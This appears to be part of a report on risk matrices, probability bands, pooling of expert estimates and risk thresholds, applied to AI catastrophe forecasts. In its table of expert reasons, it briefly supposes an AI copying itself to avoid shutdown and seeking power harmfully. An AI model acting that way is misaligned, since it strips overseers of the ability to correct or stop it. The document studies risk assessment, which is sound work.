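The best-known critique of matrices asks what a matrix would need in order to agree with the underlying numbers. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, sets out three conditions, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains for a matrix coloured green for the lowest rating, red for the highest and yellow in between:

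- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a higher expected harm than every hazard in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in probability and severity can't move a hazard from green to red without passing through yellow.
- Consistent colouring: cells that contain equal risks have the same colour. Lines of equal risk cut across rectangular cells, so no grid can achieve this everywhere, and Cox requires it only for red and green.

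These conditions rule out most designs. Hazards A and B are in cells that share an edge, and the hazard in the lower-rated cell is the larger risk. This is why a red cell can never share an edge with a green one, so a matrix needs at least three colours.

On linear axes, where each band covers an equal share of the range from zero to the maximum, the conditions determine nearly all of the colors. The left column and bottom row must be green. A three-by-three matrix can have only one red cell, in the top right corner, and a four-by-four matrix has four. In the four-by-four matrix, the bottom row covers all probabilities up to 25%, so a 24% chance of the worst outcome on the scale gets the lowest rating. That risk is not low, so a matrix with linear axes is a bad choice for rating catastrophes even when it meets Cox's conditions.

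The matrix that Australian officials use for AI projects breaks the rule for linear axes. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment* rates an "almost certain" but "insignificant" harm as medium, although the rule requires the whole "insignificant" column to be green. On logarithmic axes with equal steps, medium is reasonable, because the cell for "possible" and "moderate" lies on the same diagonal and is also medium. Whether the rating is a mistake therefore depends on the numbers that the words stand for.

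Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%. It does even worse if likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more likely hazards tend to be milder. For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix has both axes running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5, and each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75.

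| Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium, because the probability is high |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low, because both are below 0.5 |

Every hazard that this matrix rates low is worse than every hazard that it rates medium. The matrix puts all such pairs in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. This is what Cox means by "worse than useless". The example is extreme, but the frequency and severity of AI hazards are probably somewhat negatively correlated, since small mistakes happen every day and disasters are rare.

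### What logarithmic axes repair

*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic axes because they separate hazards better when the risks range widely in size. For example, suppose hazards are spread evenly over six likelihood bands and six severity bands, each a factor of ten wide, and the assessor rates each hazard by adding the exponents of its two bands. Two hazards chosen at random will be at least two steps apart 67% of the time, which makes their order certain. They will be one step apart 22% of the time, when the order is usually right, and tied 11% of the time.

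That is far better than Cox's 10%, but it depends on the hazards being spread out. If the likely ones are mild and the rare ones severe, most will lie near a single diagonal. Their ratings will then differ mainly because of which side of a boundary they fall on, as with A and B. Reducing the sums to three colours also loses much of the improvement. A designer who still wants colours can satisfy weak consistency and betweenness by leaving two diagonals of yellow between green and red.

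Even with logarithmic axes, the assessor must choose which outcome to plot. A fire might harm nobody or kill many people, and the usual convention is to rate the worst credible outcome. Clemens warns in *Risk Assessment* that this can understate a risk. Suppose an AI agent has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a $100 million loss and a 1-in-10 yearly chance of causing a $1 million loss. The worst outcome adds $10,000 a year to the expected loss and the milder one adds $100,000, so plotting only the worst leaves out more than 90% of the total.

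MIT FutureTech, a research group, avoided this choice in a survey of AI experts. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. Anyone who assigns a typical loss to each level can then use all five to calculate the expected harm.

### Whether to abandon matrices

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices and concludes that assessors should avoid them. One of the main objections is that scores such as 1 to 5 only put things in order, so adding or multiplying them is meaningless. This is right for scores without numerical limits but too strong for equal factor-of-ten bands, whose scores are rounded logarithms that assessors can add as long as they remember the rounding.

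The objection about uncertainty is harder to answer. Once an assessor has placed a hazard in a cell, readers can't tell whether the estimate covered a tenth of the cell or half the matrix. Krisper proposes that assessors instead give a range for every input and run a simulation, which produces a curve showing the probability of losing more than any given amount. Managers then compare the curve with the losses they are willing to accept. This method uses no cells and avoids reversals. But Krisper concedes that simulations can also leave out important factors, and that with either method feedback may come years too late to learn from. For a new AI system, many of the inputs would be guesses, and a smooth curve could make them look better founded than they are.

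Defenders such as the consultant Julian Talbot (2018) make a more modest claim for matrices, that they keep risk workshops on track and direct managers to the highest priorities. Talbot adds that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He may be right, but he argues from experience, and Thomas and his co-authors could not find any published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Evidence may be easier to get where events recur often. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework for matrix-based warnings that includes a consistent way to evaluate them.

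The Ministry of Defence recommends matrices mainly for rough screening early in a project, to show which hazards need detailed analysis. It advises against using a matrix to check whether a system meets a numerical limit, or as the only method for complex or high-consequence hazards. Catastrophic AI risks are both complex and high-consequence, so by this standard an AI developer could use a matrix to choose which hazards to study, but not to declare a hazard acceptable.

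Screening with a matrix also needs a margin. If each diagonal is one step on the rating scale and the developer studies only hazards rated 5 or more, it will skip some hazards rated 4 that are up to ten times worse than the mildest ones rated 5. Studying the hazards rated 4 as well would prevent this. The developer should also collect the estimates before showing anyone the matrix, because experts who know the boundaries may choose figures that attract less scrutiny.

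Matrices are an even poorer guide to spending than single bands. The expected loss at the bottom of a cell is 100 times lower than at the top, so a safeguard that is well worth its cost at the top can be a waste of money at the bottom.

### The risk levels in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*

Wisakanto and colleagues combine their likelihood levels with six severity levels to give each scenario a risk level from 0 to 9. The columns below show the minimum number of deaths for each severity level.

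| Probability | 1 | 20 | 700 | 40,000 | 3.5 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
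| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table easily passes Cox's weakest test. Every cell at level 0 is below 0.01 expected deaths, and every cell at level 9 is at least 350,000. The middle levels are much less reliable because the severity bands are so wide. Wisakanto and colleagues set the bands' limits by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21, 34 and 55, to reflect how harms from AI might cascade through society. Each band is therefore wider than the last, with widths growing from a factor of about 20 to about 140. Expected deaths within a single cell can differ by a factor of 1,400.

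Three hypothetical hazards show the effect.

| Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10,000 | 400 million | 360,000 | 6 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 120 | 7 |
| 12% | 50,000 | 6,000 | 8 |

The hazard at level 6 has 3,000 times the expected toll of the one at level 7, and 60 times that of the one at level 8. It is ranked too low partly because its cell has the same rating as the cell below it, where the probability is ten times lower. Raising its cell to level 7 would reduce the problem, but the hazard at level 8 would still rank above it.

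The gap near the bottom of the likelihood scale matters most for the worst disasters. A 1-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of eight deaths, but it gets a rating of 6 or 0 depending on whether the assessor rounds the probability up or down.

Some of the severity scale's thresholds for harms other than deaths seem to be wrong. The thresholds for money mostly follow a rate of $10 million per death, which would put the fourth level at $400 billion, but the scale gives $40 billion. The thresholds for people out of work for a year rise from 300 to 12 million over the first four levels, then drop to 15,000 at the fifth. A system that put 20,000 people out of work for a year would meet the thresholds for both the second level and the fifth. If the probability of this were 1 in 500, the risk level would be 4 or 7, depending on which threshold the assessor used.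 The project's website, PRA for AI, describes the workbook as an alpha release, so the scale can still be corrected.

An assessor using this table could avoid most of these problems by writing the expected harm next to the risk level. The assessment already contains the estimates needed to calculate it.

### How acceptable risks accumulate

The summary of an assessment under this framework gives the highest risk level found in any scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because an average would let milder scenarios dilute the worst ones. That is a good argument against averaging, but the maximum also doesn't reflect the number of scenarios, so a system with a hundred scenarios at level 5 gets the same headline figure as a system with one.

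Suppose a developer lists one hundred independent hazards, each with a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and considers each one acceptable. The chance that at least one happens is about 1% if all are at the bottom of the band and 9.5% if all are at the top. This range is roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, two bands higher than any single hazard. Clemens warns that approving hazards one by one can deceive analysts in this way.

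If the hazards share a cause, the chance of at least one event is lower than if they were independent, but several are more likely to happen together. In the extreme case, one hundred hazards, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, all happen at once or not at all. The chance of any event is then only 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected number of harms is 0.1 a year whether the hazards are independent or all happen together.

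Uncertainty raises the total further. For the AI agent in the previous section, the median probability was 3 in 10,000 but the mean was about 4 in 1,000. For a hundred such hazards, the medians add up to 0.03 events a year and the means to 0.4. A developer who adds the medians would expect one event in about 33 years, when they should expect one every two or three years.

Because risks from separate hazards add up, engineers set a limit for the total and divide it, as aviation regulators did in dividing one allowance among 100 possible failures. Nicholls, writing for chemical engineers, likewise says that published risk limits are maximums for all hazards together, and that companies must adapt them before applying them to a single scenario. A total limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, divided equally among 100 hazards, allows each only 1 in 100,000. Few AI developers could show that a hazard is that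 unlikely, so developers may have to reduce the number of hazards or accept a higher total.

Without a limit on the total, a developer can make a risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller ones, which the Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". A 1-in-500 chance that someone steals a model's weights exceeds a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the developer instead lists ten separate ways to steal them, each with a chance of 1 in 5,000, every entry is below the limit.

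An assessor can estimate the total expected harm by adding it up across the whole matrix. On a factor-of-ten matrix, ten hazards on one diagonal have about as much expected harm as one hazard on the next diagonal up, so a hundred hazards two diagonals below the worst one can double the total. Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook also produces a table of how many scenarios fall in each cell, which provides the counts for this sum.

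Scenarios may overlap because the framework has assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access one at a time, and these categories overlap by design. The same cyberattack could appear once under the model's coding knowledge and again under its internet access. An assessor has to merge such duplicates before adding up the risks, or the total will be too high.

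## Reporting experts who disagree by orders of magnitude

Experts' estimates of the same AI risk can differ by a factor of 1,000 or more. A report can show this disagreement by publishing the band each expert chose. Averaging the estimates, or asking the experts to agree on one band, usually hides it.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in threats such as AI and nuclear war or superforecasters, who had an excellent record on short-range questions. They wrote forecasts, exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading one another. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. The table gives their median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

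| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Estimates for 2100 varied far more within each group than between the two group medians, which fall in neighbouring factor-of-ten bands. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The answers of 27 of the 29 AI experts were spread fairly evenly between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

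Confidence intervals don't show this spread. One commenter on the announcement noticed that the upper ends of the 95% intervals for extinction from all causes were only two to five times the lower ends. Another explained that these intervals describe uncertainty about a group's median, not the range of its members' answers. With 80 forecasters, such an interval runs from about the 31st-lowest answer to the 50th, so it would stay the same if the 30 lowest answers all dropped to zero.

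Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will check a forecast for decades. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how high others' long-run forecasts would be.

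Participants who commented on the announcement blamed more ordinary problems. They found written comment threads a poor way to examine each other's assumptions, and one had forgotten the details of a forecast by the time feedback arrived. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts weren't a random sample either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. The briefing on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have pulled answers towards 5%.

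### Why two groups stayed apart

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and a single subject, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, whom the project found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

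Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Skeptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio |
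|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10% | 25% | 250 |
| End | 0.12% | 20% | About 170 |

Even this small change was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Such stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% described the outcome as complicated.

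Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also gave similar probabilities that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The median skeptic gave 90% and the median concerned participant 88%.

The concerned group expected AI to far exceed human ability much sooner than the skeptics did. Its median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

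These differences came from different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species, such as humans, had driven others to extinction.

Changing the question nearly removed the gap. The skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. On a factor-of-ten scale, the medians are two bands apart on the original question but share the top band on this one. A report therefore has to state the period and the event before it can describe experts as agreeing or disagreeing. Because the new question changed both, the comparison doesn't show how much of the original gap was about timing.

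### Whether past accuracy can settle the dispute

A report could give one group's estimates more weight if that group had clearly been better at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with what happened on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Judging by the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes, both groups had underestimated AI progress.

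| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but across all 38 the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were far too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Those forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60, even though the quantity is measurable and they looked only two years ahead.

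People who expected catastrophe answered the 38 near-term questions about as accurately as people who didn't, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views on long-term risk. The results therefore give little reason to discard either group's estimates.

The experts' better record on AI progress is some reason to listen to them about AI, but it has limited bearing on extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, progress in many AI abilities would not have changed participants' estimates much, and the skeptics already expected powerful AI this century.

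### The MIT study of 24 risks

A newer and larger panel gave much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the MIT survey in which experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity. It was a Delphi study, meaning that experts answered anonymously, saw a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The 272 experts did this over three rounds in late 2025 and estimated severity only for risks within their expertise.

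The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming companies and governments continued as before, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming they instead made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks and didn't fall below 5% for any.

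These figures can differ widely from the tournament's without contradicting them, because the events differ. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. One of those tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, which is much less likely than a $100 billion loss. The figures for the 18 risks also don't imply that some catastrophe is almost certain. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

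The format was poorly suited to small probabilities. In the question that MIT FutureTech published, experts allocate 100 points, with no mention of fractions of a point. An expert who believed the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 and used whole points could enter only 0 or 1, and 1 would be a hundred times too high. Rounding up can't explain the headline result, because it adds less than one percentage point to an average.

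The format could have had a larger effect by encouraging people to put a few points in every box. Wording can matter a great deal, since members of the public gave the tournament's organisers far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages. The MIT panel's estimates are a little suspicious, because even with extra safeguards it gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including AI that works less well for some groups of people. But the study's definition of catastrophe also covers harms that needn't kill anyone, such as global systemic oppression.

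Averaging hides more of the disagreement than the format does. An average of 21.5% could mean that most experts answered close to 21.5%, or that half answered 1% and half 42%. The published 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities is 16.9% to 26.4%. If about 100 experts answered, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points between individual answers, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below zero, many answers were probably well below 21.5% and some far above it. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

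The averages for all 24 risks lie between about 5% and 22%, so the highest is only about four times the lowest. Two experts judging the same risk may well have differed by a larger factor.

MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, makes the figures look firmer than they are. Its first finding is that 18 of the risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The paper describes the same numbers as averages of what the panel believed, not as tested frequencies. The team has published its data, so a reader could replace each average with a count of how many experts chose each range.

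### Two ways to pool ten estimates

Sometimes a report needs a single number, for instance to calculate expected harm. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and five put it at 0.01%.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, (5 × 10% + 5 × 0.01%) / 10, or about 5%. The geometric mean averages the logarithms instead. The logarithms of 10% and 0.01% are −1 and −4, which average −2.5, and 10^−2.5 is about 0.32%. The two means of the same ten answers differ by a factor of about 16.

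On a factor-of-ten scale, 0.32% is in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which contains none of the experts' estimates. The arithmetic mean can also fall in an empty band. If estimates on a boundary go in the higher band, the 10% estimates are in the top band and the 5% average is in the empty band below it.

The choice of method matters more as the gap widens. The table pools pairs of estimates with equal weight.

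| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% (tournament medians) | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.6 |
| 20% and 0.12% (adversarial collaboration medians) | 10% | 1.5% | 6.5 |
| 10% and 0.01% (the ten experts) | 5% | 0.32% | 16 |

#### The case for the arithmetic mean

Someone who thinks that one of the two camps is right, but has no idea which, should use the arithmetic mean of the estimates, here 5%. The same applies to expected harm. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the average of the ten experts' expected tolls is about 50,000 deaths, which is the figure the arithmetic mean gives. The geometric mean gives about 3,200.

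The arithmetic mean also stays consistent when experts split a risk into separate routes. Suppose one expert gives misuse a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe and accidents 0.1%, another gives the reverse, and the two can't both happen. Both experts put the total at 10.1%. The geometric mean is 1% for each route, which adds up to 2%, about a fifth of the total both experts gave. The arithmetic mean is 5.05% for each route, which adds up to 10.1%.

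The weakness of the arithmetic mean is that the highest estimates dominate it. If nine experts said 1 in a million and one said 10%, the mean would be about 1%, almost entirely because of one person who might be mistaken. The mean also barely changes when the low estimates do. If the five low estimates among the original ten fell from 0.01% to 1 in a billion, the mean would only fall from 5.005% to 5.000%.

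#### The case for the geometric mean

The geometric mean makes sense if the experts are all estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low. Their errors then tend to cancel, and no single high answer dominates. With nine experts at 1 in a million and one at 10%, the geometric mean is about 3 in a million.

A related method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives the same result whether the estimates are averaged before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose all ten experts learn of a test result that they agree is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Each multiplies their odds by ten, which moves the 10% estimates to about 53% and the 0.01% estimates to about 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of the new estimates is 26%, but averaging first and then applying the same evidence to the 5% mean gives 35%. The geometric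 mean of the odds gives 3.2% in either order.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Several superforecasters in the tournament answered zero, so an analyst using the geometric mean would have to replace those answers with an arbitrary small number. Suppose nine experts say 1% and the tenth says zero. Replacing the zero with 1 in a million gives a pooled estimate of 0.4%, about eight times the 0.05% that results from replacing it with 1 in a quadrillion.

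#### Choosing between them

How to summarize the estimates should depend on why the experts disagree. If most estimates cluster around one value, with a few outliers, the experts are probably making noisy guesses at the same thing, and the geometric mean is a good summary. If the experts form two camps with different theories, the geometric mean is a poor summary. In the ten-expert example, it is 0.32%, which is about 32 times too low if the high camp is right and 32 times too high if the low camp is right. The arithmetic mean would be 500 times too high if the low camp is right, but it is at least the correct figure for a bet or a budget.

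The estimates in the adversarial collaboration look much more like two camps than like noise, so an assessor who needed one number for expected harm should use the arithmetic mean. That mean would still depend on who was invited. The organisers deliberately recruited equal numbers from each side, and a panel of 20 skeptics and two concerned experts would have produced a far lower average without any new evidence about AI.

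The median is a common compromise. On the tournament's near-term questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This is good evidence for pooling forecasts in general, but it doesn't show which method is best for rare catastrophes. The median is also unstable when a panel is evenly split. If five experts say 10% and five say 0.01%, averaging the two middle forecasts gives a median of about 5%. If one expert changed sides, the median would jump to 10% or fall to 0.01%.

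### What a band hides and what pooling hides

Critics argue that risk bands let people who disagree appear to agree. This can happen in two ways, each with a different remedy.

Experts can disagree within a band, like the two assessors who privately estimated 1.1% and 9% but signed the same report. A band with both a lower and an upper limit can hide a disagreement of at most a factor of ten. Recording each expert's own estimate alongside the band shows any such disagreement.

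Experts can also choose different bands, and replacing their answers with a single band can hide a disagreement of any size. If the adversarial collaboration had published only a "consensus" band, the natural compromise would have been 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Neither group's median is in that band, and readers could not have told that the medians were 170 times apart. Combining the answers causes this problem even without bands, since a pooled figure of 1.5% would hide the gap just as well.

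If each expert's band is published, a gap of two orders of magnitude remains visible on a scale where each band spans a factor of ten. The skeptics' median would be in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the concerned experts' median would be two bands higher. For disagreements this large, the critics' objection applies mostly to consensus ratings.

Reports on extinction risk need extra bands at both ends of the scale, or a list of the individual estimates. If the lowest band is "below 1 in 10,000", the tournament's medians for extinction by 2030 would be in neighbouring bands, although one is 200 times the other. The superforecasters' estimates span 11 orders of magnitude, and most of that range would fall within the bottom band. The top band is also too wide, as on the scales discussed earlier.

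### A format that keeps the disagreement

A report can show how many experts chose each band, why they chose it and what evidence would change their minds. The table does this for the ten experts in the pooling example. The counts are invented, but the reasons and evidence come from the adversarial collaboration.

| Chance by 2100 | Experts | Main reason | Evidence that would change the estimate |
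|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 5 | More intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, and AI may soon be far more capable than people | Lower: by 2030, evaluators have found no AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 0 | | |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0 | | |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5 | The world usually changes slowly, and killing everyone would be very hard | Higher: evaluators find such an AI, or an AI is seen seeking power in harmful ways |
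| Below 1 in 10,000 | 0 | | |

The two empty rows in the middle show that none of the experts surveyed holds the compromise view. Below the table, the report should list the exact estimates, including any zeros, and explain how the experts were recruited. Otherwise readers may conclude from the counts that half of all experts put the chance at 10% or more. If the report also gives a pooled figure, it should name the pooling method.

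The last column is the hardest to fill in, because the two groups would mostly look for different evidence. In the adversarial collaboration, the most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while those for the skeptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. One of the few questions that mattered to both groups was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities such as self-copying.

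Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that even the answer to that question would reduce the gap between a typical pair, with one person from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. In a summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly to be expected, because the two sides would probably disagree less already if a single question were likely to bring them together.

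The average includes the many cases in which little changes, so it can make the evidence look less useful than it is. Rosenberg and colleagues found that at least half of each group had some question that was 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether AI had caused a catastrophe. In their example, an event with a 20% chance of happening would lower a concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 6.2%, a drop of one band. If it didn't happen, the estimate would rise only to 29.7%. Publishing both conditional estimates in advance would let readers check later whether the expert had changed their mind as promised.

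A report should also include what precautions each expert favors, because experts in different bands may want the same ones. One skeptic in the collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If the report listed only probabilities, these two would seem to disagree with the concerned group about policy too.

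## Setting limits and making decisions with bands

People usually ask for a risk estimate because they have to decide something, such as whether to pay for a safeguard or whether to release a model. A factor-of-ten band is often precise enough for that. When it isn't, they can work out how much a more precise estimate would be worth.

### The break-even test

Suppose a company could monitor its AI model for signs that someone is using it in a cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing overhead. At that rate, a company that spends $100 million a year on computing would pay $20 million a year for monitoring. If the monitoring would prevent an attack that costs $10 billion, it is worth buying when the yearly probability of the attack is above 1 in 500 ($20 million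 divided by $10 billion).

| Yearly probability of the attack | Expected loss prevented per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $1 million to $10 million | Don't buy |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10 million to $100 million | Depends on the exact figure |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $100 million to $1 billion | Buy |

In the top and bottom rows, the company doesn't need a better estimate. Two assessors who privately put the probability at 1.1% and 9% would both recommend buying, so their disagreement doesn't affect this decision.

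The middle band contains the break-even point, so the assessor has to refine the estimate. If they already have a figure in mind, such as 7 in 1,000, that would settle the choice. If they know only the band, and treat every position within it as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the probability has a 70% chance of being above 1 in 500. The mean is about 1 in 256, which makes the expected saving $39 million, so the company should buy if it has to decide now.

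More research is useful only if it might reverse that choice. Even a perfect study would save money only in the 30% of cases where the probability is below 1 in 500. Averaged over all cases, the saving for the year is about $1.7 million, so a company would do better to buy the monitoring without the study than to spend $3 million on the study first.

The calculation uses the mean, and for a very uncertain estimate the median could give the opposite answer. For the AI agent discussed earlier, the median (3 in 10,000) is below 1 in 500, while the mean (about 4 in 1,000) is above it.

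The break-even point also depends on several assumptions:

- **The safeguard always works.** If monitoring stops only half of such attacks, the break-even point rises to 1 in 250.
- **The cost and the probability cover the same period.** If the $20 million is a single payment for a system that lasts five years, the cost is $4 million a year and the break-even point falls to 1 in 2,500, which is in a different band.
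- **The safeguard has no other costs.** If false alarms drive away customers worth $10 million a year, the break-even point rises to 1 in 333.
- **The company is risk-neutral.** A risk-neutral company regards a certain loss of $20 million as exactly as bad as a 1-in-500 chance of losing $10 billion. Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance. At three times the expected loss, the break-even point is 1 in 1,500.
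- **The company counts everyone's losses.** A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, however much damage the attack does to others. If it counts only its own losses, it won't buy the monitoring unless the probability is above 1 in 100.

The last assumption is the least likely to hold. Most victims of a large cyberattack would have no say in the company's decision and no share in its profits. This is a reason to set a risk limit that the company can't trade away.

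### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit of this kind. An example might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed adapting such thresholds from industries like nuclear power to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They found that AI companies had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

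Companies had instead begun to use capability thresholds, which are abilities that oblige a developer to add safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testers can check for that ability directly, but the chance of a disastrous attack also depends on how many criminals can obtain the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

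Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a limit on risk, work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and then rely mainly on capability tests, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

Suppose the limit is a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of the $10 billion attack. Assessors expect criminals to make 20 serious attempts a year with the model, and they guess that 1 in 200 successful break-ins would spread far enough to cost $10 billion. The yearly chance is then about 0.1 times the share of attempts that succeed, so the limit is met if at most 1% of attempts succeed. The developer could set the capability threshold at a 1% success rate in realistic test attacks.

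Switching to capability tests doesn't remove the uncertainty in the risk estimate. If the developer assumes that 1 in 200 break-ins would spread that far, but the true figure is 1 in 20, a model right at the threshold carries ten times the permitted risk. Developers should publish the calculation behind a capability threshold so that outsiders can find such errors.

There is also no agreement on how strict the limits should be. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators accept a 1-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual, perhaps because they copied one another. For a single accident that kills 1,000 people, acceptable levels range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a difference of five orders of magnitude. Used alone, the individual limit would be a poor one for AI, because if a system exposed all 8 billion people to that level of risk, about 8,000 would die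 each year.

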